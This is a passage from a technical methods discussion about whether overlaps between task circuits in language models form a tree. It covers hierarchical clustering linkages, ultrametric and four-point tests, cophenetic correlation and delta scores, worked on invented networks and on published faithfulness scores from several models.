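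The table of cross-task faithfulness is not symmetric, so the resulting tree can depend on whether rows or columns are compared. Kisako and colleagues compare rows, so two circuits are close if they succeed and fail on the same tasks. For their faithfulness tree, Hanna and colleagues compare what would be columns in the table above, so two tasks are close if the same circuits can perform them. If we compare columns for the same ten tasks and scores, the distance of arithmetic parsing from arithmetic in digits falls to 0.98 and its distance from hypernyms rises to 1.65. Its nearest neighbours are then the two arithmetic tasks, so it would probably have been grouped with them in this model if Kisako and colleagues had compared columns.

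A join in one of these dendrograms therefore means that the tasks below it have similar profiles, by the measure and in the direction the researchers chose. The tasks need not share a set of components, as they would below a branch in a tree produced by nested sharing. Clustering profiles is still reasonable, since they use more of the data than a single pairwise score and can average out some of the noise, but it is a less direct guide to whether the sharing is nested.

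It is also unclear how much the dendrograms distort the distances between profiles, because neither Kisako and colleagues nor Hanna and colleagues, in their early preprint, report how closely each tree reproduces those distances. Kisako and colleagues do report how well the trees for different models agree, but two trees can agree while both fit their own data badly. Neither text gives bootstrap support, the share of resampled data sets in which a given group reappears.

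## Why does hierarchical clustering return a tree from any data?

Hanna et al. and Kisako et al. built their task trees with hierarchical clustering. This method produces a complete tree from any table of distances, so getting a tree is no evidence that the shared computation is nested.

### Joining the closest pair

Each round of the procedure joins the two closest groups, at a height equal to the distance between them, and then calculates the new group's distance to each of the others. For n tasks this takes n − 1 joins (Murtagh and Legendre, 2011, *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*). Some pair of groups is always the closest, so there is always a next join, and no step tests whether the distances fit a tree. Even a table of random numbers would give a complete dendrogram. *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (Murtagh and Contreras, 2011) calls the procedure greedy, meaning that it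 never undoes a join, even if later ones make it look like a mistake. The procedure also doesn't determine how many families of tasks there are. To get separate families, a researcher has to cut the dendrogram at some height, and *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) points out that the choice of height must come from outside the algorithm.

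Hierarchical clustering can go wrong on the invented network that adds or copies, in digits or in words. Subtracting the overlap between two tasks from 1 gives the distance between them. Two tasks with the same operation share 6 of the 12 components in their circuits, so their distance is 0.50. Tasks with the same format share 5 of 13 (0.62), and tasks that differ in both share 2 of 16 (0.88).

| | Adding in digits | Adding in words | Copying in digits | Copying in words |
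|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding in digits | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Adding in words | 0.50 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Copying in digits | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Copying in words | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0 |

The two adding tasks join first, at 0.50. (The copying tasks are equally close, but the order makes no difference here.) Average linkage sets the distance from this pair to copying in digits at the mean of 0.62 and 0.88, or about 0.75. Copying in digits is closer than that to copying in words, so the copying tasks join next, also at 0.50. The four distances between the two pairs again average about 0.75, which is the height of the last join:

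- all four tasks (0.75)
  - adding in digits and adding in words (0.50)
  - copying in digits and copying in words (0.50)

In the table, adding in digits is closer to copying in digits than to copying in words, but in the tree it is equally far from both. The tree therefore doesn't show the sharing by format, although six of the 16 components serve a format.

The dendrogram also does not show that anything is missing. A second invented network has six backbone components, four for each operation, five for each single task and none for formats, so its sharing is perfectly nested. Tasks with the same operation share 10 of 20 components and all other pairs share 6 of 24, so the distances are 0.50 and 0.75. This network's dendrogram matches the first network's to two decimal places.

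The tree groups the tasks by operation rather than by format only because each operation has four components and each format has three. If those counts were reversed, the distances of 0.50 and 0.62 would swap and the tree would group the tasks by format.

### Four linkages

Versions of the algorithm differ mainly in the linkage, the rule for working out the new distances after a join. Most of the common rules are special cases of one formula that Lance and Williams published in the 1960s. When groups i and j join, their distance to any other group k becomes

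d(i ∪ j, k) = αᵢ d(i, k) + αⱼ d(j, k) + β d(i, j) + γ |d(i, k) − d(j, k)|

The four coefficients determine the linkage. For example, setting αᵢ and αⱼ to ½, β to 0 and γ to −½ gives the smaller of the two old distances, which is single linkage. In the table, nᵢ is the number of tasks in group i, and D is a squared distance.

| Linkage | New distance to group k | Tends to produce | Last join in the crossed example |
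|---|---|---|---|
| Single | the smaller of d(i, k) and d(j, k) | long chains | 0.62 |
| Complete | the larger of d(i, k) and d(j, k) | compact groups | 0.88 |
| Average | (nᵢ d(i, k) + nⱼ d(j, k)) / (nᵢ + nⱼ) | fairly compact groups | 0.75 |
| Ward | the square root of ((nᵢ + nₖ) D(i, k) + (nⱼ + nₖ) D(j, k) − nₖ D(i, j)) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ) | groups of similar size | 0.95 |

Single linkage joins two groups as soon as one member of the first is close to one member of the second. Suppose ten tasks form a line in which each shares a lot of computation with the next, but the first and last share almost nothing. Single linkage can still put all ten in one group at a low height in the tree, an effect called chaining.

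Complete linkage joins two groups only when their most distant members are fairly close. This prevents chains, but it can also create divisions. For example, if four points lie on a line, each 1 away from the next, software that joins one pair at a time, starting with the first in its list, pairs the first two points and then the last two. The two middle points end up in different groups, although they are as close to each other as each is to its partner. Average linkage groups these four points the same way.

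The increase in spread that Ward linkage keeps as small as possible at each join is

nᵢ nⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ) × (distance between the centres of the two groups)²

If the centres are 1 apart, the Ward criterion is 0.9 for adding a single task to a group of nine and 2.5 for joining two groups of five. Ward linkage therefore adds stray tasks to groups early and joins large groups late. Murtagh and Contreras say that this makes the tree more balanced, which is often an advantage in practice. That balance is less desirable if a network really has one large family of tasks and one very small one.

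### Ward linkage and overlaps

The formula for Ward linkage uses the centre of a group, so it assumes that each task is a point in Euclidean space, where distances are measured in straight lines. Murtagh and Legendre explain that the method needs squared Euclidean distances. But the update rule is only arithmetic, so it runs on any table of dissimilarities. A researcher who gives it overlaps will normally get a tree, with no warning that the input is unsuitable.

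No set of points in Euclidean space has the distances in the crossed example. For any four points in a Euclidean space of any dimension, the squares of the two diagonals cannot add up to more than the squares of the four sides. If the tasks are placed in the order adding in digits, adding in words, copying in words and copying in digits, the sides are 0.50, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.62, and their squares add up to 1.26. The diagonals are both 0.88, and their squares add up to 1.53. The groups therefore have no centres, so Ward linkage has no spread to minimise. It still produces a tree that groups the tasks by operation, with the last join at 0.95.

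Taking the square root of every distance first avoids the problem in this example, because it makes the distances Euclidean. Kisako and colleagues cluster profiles, which also avoids it because the numbers in a profile can serve as coordinates. In the crossed example, profiles made from the overlaps are 0.80 apart for tasks that share an operation, 1.02 for tasks that share a format and 1.25 for tasks that share neither. Ward linkage again groups the tasks by operation.

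Murtagh and Legendre found that two functions for "Ward" clustering in the statistical language R gave different results for the same table of distances, because only one of them required the user to square the distances beforehand. This difference can change which groups appear, so researchers who use Ward linkage need to report which version they used and whether they squared the distances.

### Agreement between linkages

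All four linkages produce trees of the same shape for the crossed example, with the tasks split by operation. Such agreement between methods with different biases doesn't by itself establish that the groups are a property of the data.

A dendrogram can represent a set of distances exactly only if they are ultrametric, meaning that among any three items the two largest distances are equal. Martínez-Pérez (2014) notes in *On the properties of α-unchaining single linkage hierarchical clustering* that single, complete and average linkage all return such distances unchanged, so the three methods agree when the data form a real tree. But their agreement does not show that the distances are ultrametric. The distances between adding in digits, adding in words and copying in digits are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.88, which are not ultrametric, and the linkages still agree on the groups because they all begin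 with the closest pairs, and 0.50 is smaller than 0.62.

*Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2010) gives an even smaller example, with three points on a line, each 1 away from the next. If the software joins all tied groups at once, single, complete and average linkage give identical dendrograms, even in their heights. All three points join at a height of 1, although the two end points are 2 apart.

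In the crossed example, the last join is at height 0.62 with single linkage and 0.88 with complete linkage, which are the smallest and largest distances between the two pairs. The difference shows that the distances are not ultrametric, but a reader cannot see it in a single dendrogram, which gives only one height for each join.

Disagreement between linkages is also weak evidence. It shows that the distances are not exactly ultrametric, which is true of almost any real measurements. Components that cut across families could cause the disagreement, but so could noise around a real tree. A researcher can conclude only that the data are compatible with more than one tree.

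One linkage rule can give several trees from the same data. Carlsson and Mémoli describe five points for which the usual form of complete linkage gives three different trees, depending on the order of the points. The same can happen in the crossed example if each format has four components, as each operation already does. Two tasks are then equally close, at 0.57, whether they share an operation or a format. Software that breaks ties by taking the first pair in the list will group the tasks by operation if the two adding tasks come first, and by format if the two digit tasks come first.

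Joining all tied groups at once would avoid this, because all four tasks would join at 0.57 in a single step. That is about as close as the method comes to returning no tree, but it happens only when the distances are exactly equal, which is rare for measured overlaps.

### The theory behind single linkage

Carlsson and Mémoli asked whether a few reasonable conditions could single out one method of hierarchical clustering. They treat a dendrogram as a table of distances, where the distance between two items is the height at which they first belong to the same group. They then set three conditions:

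- Two items on their own must join at the distance between them.
- If the items are mapped to another data set so that no distance grows, no pair may join at a greater height than before.
- No pair may join at a height below the smallest distance in the data.

Only single linkage satisfies all three. Complete and average linkage fail the second. For example, if A and C are 3 apart, B and C are 4 apart, and A and B are 5 apart, complete linkage joins A and C at 3. If the distance between A and B shrinks to 2 and the others stay the same, A joins B first, and C joins them at 4. A and C are now further apart in the tree, although the distance between them has not changed.

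Single linkage gives the largest ultrametric that never exceeds the original distances. If no distance changes by more than a given amount, neither does any pair's joining height. *On Hamming-Lipschitz Type Stability of the Subdominant (Minmax) Ultrametric* (2026) reports that Mikhailov extended a more general form of this stability result in 2025 to all metric spaces, including unbounded infinite ones.

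Complete linkage has no such guarantee. In the example of three points on a line, moving the third point outwards, however slightly, raises the last join from 1 to just over 2.

The guarantee for single linkage covers the heights at which groups join, but not which groups appear. Giving each format four components and each operation three, instead of the other way round, changes each distance by at most 0.12 and, as the theorem requires, each joining height by at most the same amount. But the tree now groups tasks by format instead of by operation, so it gives a completely different answer about which tasks belong together.

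Practitioners generally prefer average and complete linkage to single linkage, which Carlsson and Mémoli call seemingly paradoxical. The main reason is chaining. Single linkage gives the same dendrogram for many points spaced 1 apart along a line as for the same number of points all at distance 1 from one another, though most people would call the first set a string and the second a tight cluster. Carlsson and Mémoli suggest that a good method should also take into account how densely the points are packed. Martínez-Pérez designed two variants of single linkage that resist chaining, but reports that the first loses single linkage's stability. He also cites his earlier proof that no stable solution to this chaining effect exists within a broad class of related methods.

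Researchers building a tree of tasks therefore have to choose between a method with good guarantees that tends to produce chains and methods that give neater groups but whose trees can change abruptly. None of these results helps determine whether the tasks form a tree, because all these methods produce a dendrogram by definition.

### Clustering without a true tree

Hierarchical clustering can be defended as a way to describe data rather than to prove that a tree exists. In *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees*, Chakerian and Holmes (2010) explain that a tree in the study of evolution is often a quantity to estimate ("the true tree, if one exists"), while a tree in hierarchical clustering is a description of the data. Carlsson and Mémoli likewise say that clustering can suggest hypotheses for the science behind the data. Murtagh and Contreras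 call the dendrogram a convenient representation and accept that answers drawn from it, such as the number of useful groups, may depend on the application.

This is a good defence of much ordinary practice. Eleven tasks have 55 pairwise overlaps, and a dendrogram at least puts similar tasks next to each other. It can also give researchers a hypothesis to test. In the crossed example, the tree suggests that the adding tasks share components that the copying tasks do not use. A researcher could look for these components, disable them and check whether only the adding tasks get worse. The hypothesis would be correct even though the sharing as a whole is not a tree.

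The defence is weaker when researchers use the tree to choose hypotheses. The same network has components for digits, but no group in the tree consists of just the two digit tasks, adding and copying. A researcher who looked for shared components only where the tree has a branch would miss the digit components. The table of distances does contain a clue to them, since tasks with the same format are 0.62 apart and tasks that share only the backbone are 0.88 apart.

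## How well does a tree fit the measured overlaps?

A crossed network and a nested one can give the same dendrogram, so evidence for or against a tree has to come from the distances used to build the dendrogram. Some measures of fit compare those distances with a finished tree, while others test the distances without first building a tree.

### The three-point condition

A dendrogram can match a set of distances exactly only if they are ultrametric. If tasks i and j join first and k joins them later, k meets both at the same height, so the two largest of the three distances are equal. This three-point condition can be written as an inequality that must hold for every choice of i, j and k:

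d(i, k) ≤ max{ d(i, j), d(j, k) }

Roch (2010), in *Tree-metric theorem*, proves the converse, that any ultrametric distances come from a rooted tree whose leaves are all equally far from the root. The proof repeatedly joins the closest pair and treats it as one item, much as hierarchical clustering does. With ultrametric distances, this loses no information because each other item is equally far from both members of the pair.

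In the crossed example, where a network adds or copies in digits or in words, every group of three tasks has distances of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.88, so all four groups fail the condition by 0.26. In the nested network, which has an almost identical dendrogram, every group of three has distances of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75, so every group meets it.

Measured distances will almost never pass exactly. The useful question is how far they are from passing.

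### Cophenetic correlation

The most common answer is the cophenetic correlation, which goes back to a 1962 paper by Robert Sokal and James Rohlf. Write x(i, j) for the original distance between two tasks and t(i, j) for the height at which the dendrogram joins them, with x̄ and t̄ for the averages over all pairs. The cophenetic correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists:

c = Σ (x(i, j) − x̄)(t(i, j) − t̄) / √( Σ (x(i, j) − x̄)² · Σ (t(i, j) − t̄)² )

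Each sum runs over all pairs of tasks. For the crossed example with average linkage, the lists are:

| Pairs | Original distance | Height in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pairs with the same operation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 pairs with the same format | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 2 pairs that share neither | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The correlation is 0.74. The nested network scores 1, so the measure separates two networks that the dendrograms do not.

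The R Project's documentation says that one can argue for a dendrogram as a summary of the data if the cophenetic correlation is high, and that otherwise the dendrogram only describes what the algorithm did. It gives no threshold for a high correlation. PRIMER-e's *Cophenetic correlation*, part of a statistics package's manual, gives an example with a value of 0.958.

A value like that is possible even when the overlaps contain a crossing. Suppose a network has two families of four tasks, each with the same pattern of sharing as the crossed example. The families share nothing with each other, so every distance between them is 1. Average linkage separates the families correctly and groups tasks by operation within each one. The cophenetic correlation rises from 0.74 to 0.935 because the 16 pairs that span the families fit perfectly and outnumber the 12 pairs within them. A high correlation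 for a set of linguistic and arithmetic tasks might therefore reflect only the broad division between the two families, even if the branches within each were wrong.

In small examples, the measure also stays high even when the data don't favor one tree. If each format has four components, as each operation does, there is no reason to prefer one tree over the other, but the correlation is still 0.50 for whichever tree the software draws. Correlation also ignores the scale of the heights, so single, complete, average and Ward linkage all score 0.74 on the original crossed example, even though the heights of their last joins range from 0.62 to 0.95.

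The same formula can compare two dendrograms, which was Sokal and Rohlf's original purpose. Kisako and colleagues use it this way to compare the trees from their five language models, so their correlations don't measure how well each tree fits the distances it was built from. The correlations among Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B are between 0.95 and 0.98, while those between Llama-3.1-8B and the other models are between 0.45 and 0.59.

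### The closest ultrametric

A poor score might be the fault of the clustering algorithm, since a different tree could fit better. To rule this out, one can look for the ultrametric closest to the data. If D(i, j) is the measured distance and T(i, j) the distance in the tree, the error is

( Σ |T(i, j) − D(i, j)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

This is the total error when p = 1, is based on squared errors when p = 2, and approaches the largest single error as p grows.

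The choice of p greatly affects how hard it is to find the best tree, as *Fitting Distances by Tree Metrics Minimizing the Total Error* (Cohen-Addad, Das and colleagues, 2021) explains in its review of earlier work. Minimizing the total error or the squared errors is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that always finds the best tree. The paper gives a fast algorithm whose total error is at most a constant multiple of the best possible. For the largest error, an exact algorithm has been known since 1993, and its running time is proportional to the number of pairs.

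Single linkage gives one such solution after one adjustment. Its heights are never above the measured distances, so we find the largest shortfall and raise every height by half of it. In the crossed example, single linkage joins adding in digits and copying in words at a height of 0.62, but their measured distance is 0.88. The shortfall is 0.26, so no ultrametric can have a largest error below 0.13.

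The hardness results matter little for the task trees in published studies. Ten tasks have 34,459,425 possible rooted trees with two branches at each split, and a computer can check them all. In the crossed example, no ultrametric fits better than the average-linkage tree, so the misfit comes from the data. That tree's largest error is 0.13 and its total error is 0.52, while a tree split by format has a total error of at least 0.75.

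But the preference for operation over format depends on how we measure error. *Fitting Tree Metrics and Ultrametrics in Data Streams* (2025) also discusses problems where the aim is to change as few distances as possible, whatever the size of the changes. The two trees tie by that standard, because raising the two same-format distances to 0.88 gives an exact tree by operation, and raising the two same-operation distances to 0.88 gives an exact tree by format.

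### The four-point condition

An ultrametric tree requires every task to be equally far from the root. This is restrictive, because one task may need more components of its own than another. An additive tree drops this requirement. Each branch has its own length, and the distance between two tasks is the length of the path between them.

Four items are enough to test for this. If w and x are at one end of a middle branch and y and z at the other, the distances pair up into three sums:

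- d(w, x) + d(y, z), which leaves out the middle branch
- d(w, y) + d(x, z), which includes it twice
- d(w, z) + d(x, y), which also includes it twice

Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two within-pair distances. The four-point condition, usually credited to Peter Buneman, says that the two largest sums must be equal. In a tree, these are the two sums that include the middle branch, and they exceed the third by twice that branch's length. The main theorem, stated in *Tree metrics* (Roch, 2012), is that a set of distances fits an additive tree exactly when every group of four items meets this condition. The tree is then unique. Every ultrametric also meets the condition, because a tree whose leaves are all equally distant from the root is a special kind of additive tree.

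In the crossed example, the three sums are 1.00 for pairs that share an operation, 1.23 for pairs that share a format and 1.75 for pairs that share neither. The two largest sums differ by 0.52, so a tree doesn't fit even if its branches can have different lengths.

### Delta scores

Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, turned the condition into a score that biologists can use before they estimate a tree. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the three sums from largest to smallest, then

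δ = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ − m₃)

By convention, δ is 0 when all three sums are equal. A δ of 0 means the distances fit a tree. A δ of 1 means the two smaller sums are equal, so two ways of pairing the items have equally strong support. The crossed example has a δ of 0.52/0.75, or 0.69. When each format and each operation has four components, δ is exactly 1.

For more than four tasks, researchers average the score over every group of four. They can also average over only the groups that contain a particular task, to find which tasks cause the conflict. Holland and colleagues report that removing the worst items made the estimated trees more accurate. In simulations, the method could pick out a single sequence recombined from two parents if the parents were different enough and neither dominated the mixture. A task that draws on two families of tasks would probably be hard to detect if the families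 are similar or the task relies mostly on one.

Gray, Bryant and Greenhill (2010), in *On the shape and fabric of human history*, calculated delta scores for 12 Indo-European languages. One was Sranan, a creole of Surinam with words from both English and Dutch, so no single position in a tree of Germanic languages is right for it. Sranan had the highest score, 0.29, but the average for all 12 was 0.23, which is a small difference for a language whose mixed history is well known. The average for the double crossed network described above is also lower than one might expect, at 0.34, because 36 of the 70 groups of four take two tasks from each family and fit a tree perfectly.

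Gray and colleagues think that dividing by m₁ − m₃ obscures some of the signal, and they prefer the Q-residual, (m₁ − m₂)², calculated after rescaling the distances so that their average is 1. The two scores can disagree about which of two datasets is more like a tree. A set of Polynesian languages had a much higher delta score than the 12 Indo-European ones (0.41 against 0.23), which suggests it is less like a tree, but a slightly lower Q-residual (0.02 against 0.03).

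Even a low score does not show what produced the tree. *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* (Murawaki, 2015) simulated dialects that share words through contact with their neighbours, not through common ancestry. Under the standard methods, such a group can still look like a tree if the network of contacts is also tree-shaped, for example with small dialects arranged around one large centre. Similarly, a low score for a neural network would be compatible with a tree of shared components, but would not show that the network sorts its inputs by successive decisions.

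### A false alarm from unequal circuits

Overlap can make perfectly nested sharing fail these tests. In another invented network, two components serve tasks A, B and C, and two more serve only A and B. The tasks also have 1, 7 and 3 components of their own, so their circuits have 5, 11 and 5 components.

| Pair | Shared components | Components in either circuit | Distance (1 − overlap) | Components in only one of the two |
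|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 12 | 0.67 | 8 |
| A and C | 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 6 |
| B and C | 2 | 14 | 0.86 | 12 |

The distances 0.67, 0.75 and 0.86 are not ultrametric, but no two components cross. C shares the same two components with A as with B, and its distance from B is greater than its distance from A only because of the size of B's circuit.

This won't happen if all circuits are the same size, because equal sharing then gives equal overlap. Kisako and colleagues use circuits of equal size for their main results. Hanna and colleagues let the size vary, and their average circuit for coloured objects is about four times as large as the one for verb agreement. We would therefore expect the overlaps Hanna and colleagues measured to depart somewhat from an ultrametric even if the sharing were perfectly nested.

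The last column of the table counts the components that belong to exactly one of the two circuits, known as the symmetric difference. These counts fit an additive tree whenever the sharing is nested, because each component adds 1 to the length of one branch. (They are less suitable for clustering. A and C are the closest pair by this count, so hierarchical clustering would join them first and draw the wrong tree.)

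With only three tasks, however, fitting an additive tree is no achievement. Any three distances do so if none is larger than the sum of the other two, and the overlap distances in the table pass as well. To get a real test we can add an imaginary task with an empty circuit. Its distance from every other task is the size of that task's circuit:

- A to B plus C to the empty circuit: 8 + 5 = 13
- A to C plus B to the empty circuit: 6 + 11 = 17
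- B to C plus A to the empty circuit: 12 + 5 = 17

The two largest sums are equal, so the delta score is 0. Each exceeds the third sum by 4, so the middle branch has length 2, which is the number of components that only A and B share. The overlap distances fail the same test. The overlap distance from a circuit to an empty one is always 1, and the delta score is 0.56.

Adding the empty circuit also lets the four-point condition detect crossings it would otherwise miss. An additive tree has no root, so a component only splits the tasks into users and non-users. Gray and colleagues explain that a tree can represent a set of splits if none of them contradict each other. Two splits contradict each other only if some task uses both components, another uses only the first, another uses only the second and another uses neither. Two components cross if the first three kinds of task exist, even without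 the fourth. For example, with four tasks, a component used by A, B and C crosses one used by C and D, but the four-point condition can't detect this because every task uses at least one of them. The imaginary task uses neither, so including it makes the crossing detectable.

For three real tasks and the empty circuit, the four-point condition depends only on how many components each pair of tasks shares. The two smallest of these three counts must be equal. The nested table passes, with counts of 4, 2 and 2, and the crossed example fails, with 6, 5 and 2. This is probably the simplest test to run on a component-by-task table. A failure too large to be explained by errors in the table rules out nested sharing, but a pass does not prove it, because equal numbers of crossing components can cancel. For example, if three components served only A and B, one served only A and C, and one served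 only B and C, the counts would pass even though the sets cross.

Software for computing delta scores may have the distance built in. The *delta.score* function, by Potts and Schliep, uses the Hamming distance, which for two circuits is the number of components that only one of them uses. The result will differ from a delta score based on overlap.

### A false pass from small overlaps

The opposite mistake is possible when circuits share almost nothing. All the distances are then close to 1, so a tree that puts every pair at a distance of 1 fits them well, as does nearly any other tree with its joins near 1.

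We can produce this in the crossed example by giving each task 900 extra components of its own. The pattern of sharing stays the same, but the distances all fall between 0.996 and 0.999.

| Network | Largest error of the closest ultrametric | Cophenetic correlation | Delta score | Q-residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossed | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Crossed, with four components per format | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
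| Crossed, with 900 extra components per task | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.00001 |

The largest error and the Q-residual fall almost to zero because they measure conflict relative to the whole distance. The cophenetic correlation and the delta score still reflect the crossing because they measure conflict relative to the differences between distances. But because they depend on those differences, a few wrongly assigned components can change either score completely when the differences are tiny.

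*The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (Murtagh, 2008) shows how easily random data can look ultrametric. In an ultrametric, every three points form either an equilateral triangle or an isosceles one with a short base. Murtagh generated 100 random lists of zeros and ones, sampled 300 triangles and counted those with either shape, allowing the two larger angles to differ by up to 2 degrees.

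| Entries in each list | Share of triangles that look ultrametric | Of which equilateral |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Each list corresponds to one task's column in a component-by-task table. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a column of its table is longer than Murtagh's longest list. Randomly chosen circuits of equal size in that model would probably pass the triangle test nearly every time.

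Murtagh views this result favourably because very high-dimensional data should be easier to search and cluster if they have a simple hierarchical structure. But the structure is too simple for studying shared computation, since a set of equilateral triangles corresponds to a tree in which all tasks join at one point. When Murtagh generated two distinct clusters in 20,000 dimensions, 0.74 of the triangles were isosceles with a short base and only 0.22 were equilateral. Anyone who uses this test on circuits should report the isosceles triangles separately, because only they indicate groups.

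Real circuits are less extreme than random ones. But Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.11, so a tree that joined all tasks at a distance of 0.89 would still miss the typical pair of formal tasks by only 0.04. A small average error would therefore be weak support for the branches in their overlap tree.

### Testing the published scores

Kisako and colleagues published the cross-task faithfulness scores for all ten of their tasks, so we can apply these tests to real models. The delta scores below come from recalculating the study's tables and do not appear in the study. Each pair of tasks has two faithfulness scores, one in each direction, but fitting a tree requires a single distance per pair. The recalculation therefore divides each score by the score of the target task's own circuit, averages the two directions and subtracts the result from 1.

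In Qwen3-8B, for example, the arithmetic circuit scores 0.40 on spelling out and the spelling-out circuit scores 0.98, a ratio of 0.41. On arithmetic, the spelling-out circuit scores 0.48 and the arithmetic circuit scores 0.60, a ratio of 0.80. The two ratios average 0.60, so the distance between the tasks is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

Two groups of four tasks give very different results. The first contains arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, spelling out a formula and writing one. Its three sums in Qwen3-8B are 0.06, 0.68 and 0.69, for a delta score of 0.02. The other group contains arithmetic in digits, spelling out, arithmetic parsing and sentence parsing. Its sums are 0.92, 1.14 and 1.43, for a score of 0.57. The same calculation for the other models gives:

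| Model | Delta score, calculating and transcribing | Delta score, with the two parsing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The calculating and transcribing tasks fit a tree closely in all five models, with the two kinds of arithmetic on one side and the two kinds of transcription on the other. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two largest sums is so small that rounding in the published scores could account for it. By contrast, the invented network that adds or copies scores 0.69. A close fit doesn't rule out components for digits or words, however. A component for digits could serve both transcription tasks as well as arithmetic in digits. This wouldn't conflict with an additive tree, because the component would only lengthen the branch leading to the fourth task.

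The group with the parsing tasks is much less consistent. It is close to a tree in Llama-3.1-8B but far from one in the three Qwen3 models. The score for Gemma-2-2B is especially uncertain, because the circuit for arithmetic parsing recovers only 0.24 of performance on its own task. Kisako and colleagues warn that dividing by such small values can inflate the scores.

A wider check can use the six tasks with Qwen3-8B scores in the earlier table: arithmetic in digits, spelling out, the two parsing tasks, verb agreement and hypernyms. They form 15 groups of four, with an average delta score of 0.28. The conflict is concentrated in the six groups that contain both arithmetic and sentence parsing, which average 0.53, while the other nine average 0.11. Without sentence parsing, five groups remain, with an average of 0.10.

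The main reason seems to be that spelling out is fairly close to both arithmetic (0.40) and sentence parsing (0.43), which are far from each other (0.80). Spelling out would show this pattern if it shared some components with arithmetic and others with sentence parsing. A less interesting explanation is that the spelling-out circuit probably has spare edges. Arithmetic parsing, which "floats" in the dendrograms, has the lowest average overlap of the six tasks (0.23). This doesn't conflict with an additive tree, which can give an isolated task a long branch of its own.

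Some individual delta scores are too sensitive to rounding to interpret. The score for arithmetic, the two parsing tasks and hypernyms is 0.67, but their sums are 1.50, 1.47 and 1.46, which are so close that rounding alone could change the score a lot.

Some of the distances violate the triangle inequality, which rules out an exact additive tree. In Qwen3-8B, arithmetic is 0.10 from word problems, and word problems are 0.21 from spelling out, but arithmetic is 0.40 from spelling out, more than the other two distances combined. This can happen because the definition of faithfulness doesn't require the triangle inequality to hold. Word problems are close to both other tasks because their circuit does as well on arithmetic as arithmetic's own circuit and recovers 0.79 as much on spelling out as that task's own circuit.

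Adding 0.09 to every distance removes this violation. It doesn't change any delta score, because all three sums rise by the same amount, and in the tree it only lengthens the branches that lead to single tasks. Adding a constant can't remove the conflict among the parsing tasks.

These results cover a few chosen cases out of the 210 groups of four that ten tasks can form, and the published scores have no error bars. Averaging the two directions also discards the asymmetry between them, which is one of the clearest features of the data.

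### What to compare a score with

A delta score of 0.28 or a cophenetic correlation of 0.74 is hard to interpret without scores from other data for comparison. Murawaki notes that there is no known statistical test for comparing delta scores, and instead uses published values as a reference, such as 0.22 for Indo-European languages and 0.25 for Ainu dialects. Those values are a poor basis for judging neural networks, because the distances and sources of error are different.

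Shuffling the distances gives a better comparison. The six distances between four tasks can be paired into three sums in 15 ways, so we can try every arrangement. For the calculating and transcribing tasks, the real arrangement has the lowest delta score of all 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and the three Qwen3 models, and the second lowest in Gemma-2-2B. The lowest score would occur by chance 1 time in 15, so one group of four tasks in one model can't give stronger evidence than that. The five models are also not independent of each other. For the group with the parsing tasks in Qwen3-8B, ten of the 15 arrangements score 0.57 or less. A score of 0.57 is about what these distances would give if they were assigned at random, so it is not good evidence of a specific crossing.

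Larger tables need random samples of shuffles. PRIMER-e's *Similarity profiles (SIMPROF)* describes a test that compares a statistic from the real data with its values in 999 randomised versions. The test rejects the hypothesis of no structure at the 5% level if at most 49 of those values equal or exceed the real one. Ecologists run it repeatedly down a dendrogram to decide which branches to interpret. Greenacre, in *A simple permutation test for clusteredness*, proposes a related test that also indicates where to cut the tree, and uses random matrices to check how often the test finds clusters that are not there. The randomised data must resemble the real data in respects other than the structure being tested. *Significant distinct branches of hierarchical trees* finds, from 5,000 randomisations per data set, that the range of tightness expected by chance in a branch depends on how many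 items the branch contains.

For a component-by-task table, the shuffle should keep the size of every circuit and the number of tasks that each component serves. Otherwise a shared backbone, which is compatible with any tree, could make the real table differ from the shuffled ones. Cross-task faithfulness is harder to shuffle properly, because scoring a shuffled circuit requires new runs of the model. Rearranging the published scores, as above, is only a rough substitute.

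If the measured overlaps fit a tree better than shuffled data do, they have some structure, but it may not be a tree. Overlaps from a large network with crossed operations and formats would also differ clearly from their shuffles. To test whether a tree could have produced the data, a researcher has to fit the best tree, generate many tables from it, add errors at the rate expected from the circuit-finding method, and calculate the score for each table. If the real data fit worse than nearly all of the simulated tables, a tree with errors of that size is an unlikely explanation.

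The sharing in the nested network with distances of 0.50 and 0.75 is a perfect tree, but its delta score averages roughly 0.15 if each distance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. With errors of that size, the crossed example's gap of 0.52 between the two largest sums would be five standard deviations from what that tree predicts. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.15, the gap would be less than two standard deviations from the prediction, and the crossing could easily be noise. If all the true distances are equal and the errors are independent and symmetric, the average delta score is exactly 0.5, because the middle sum is as likely to be near the largest as near the smallest.

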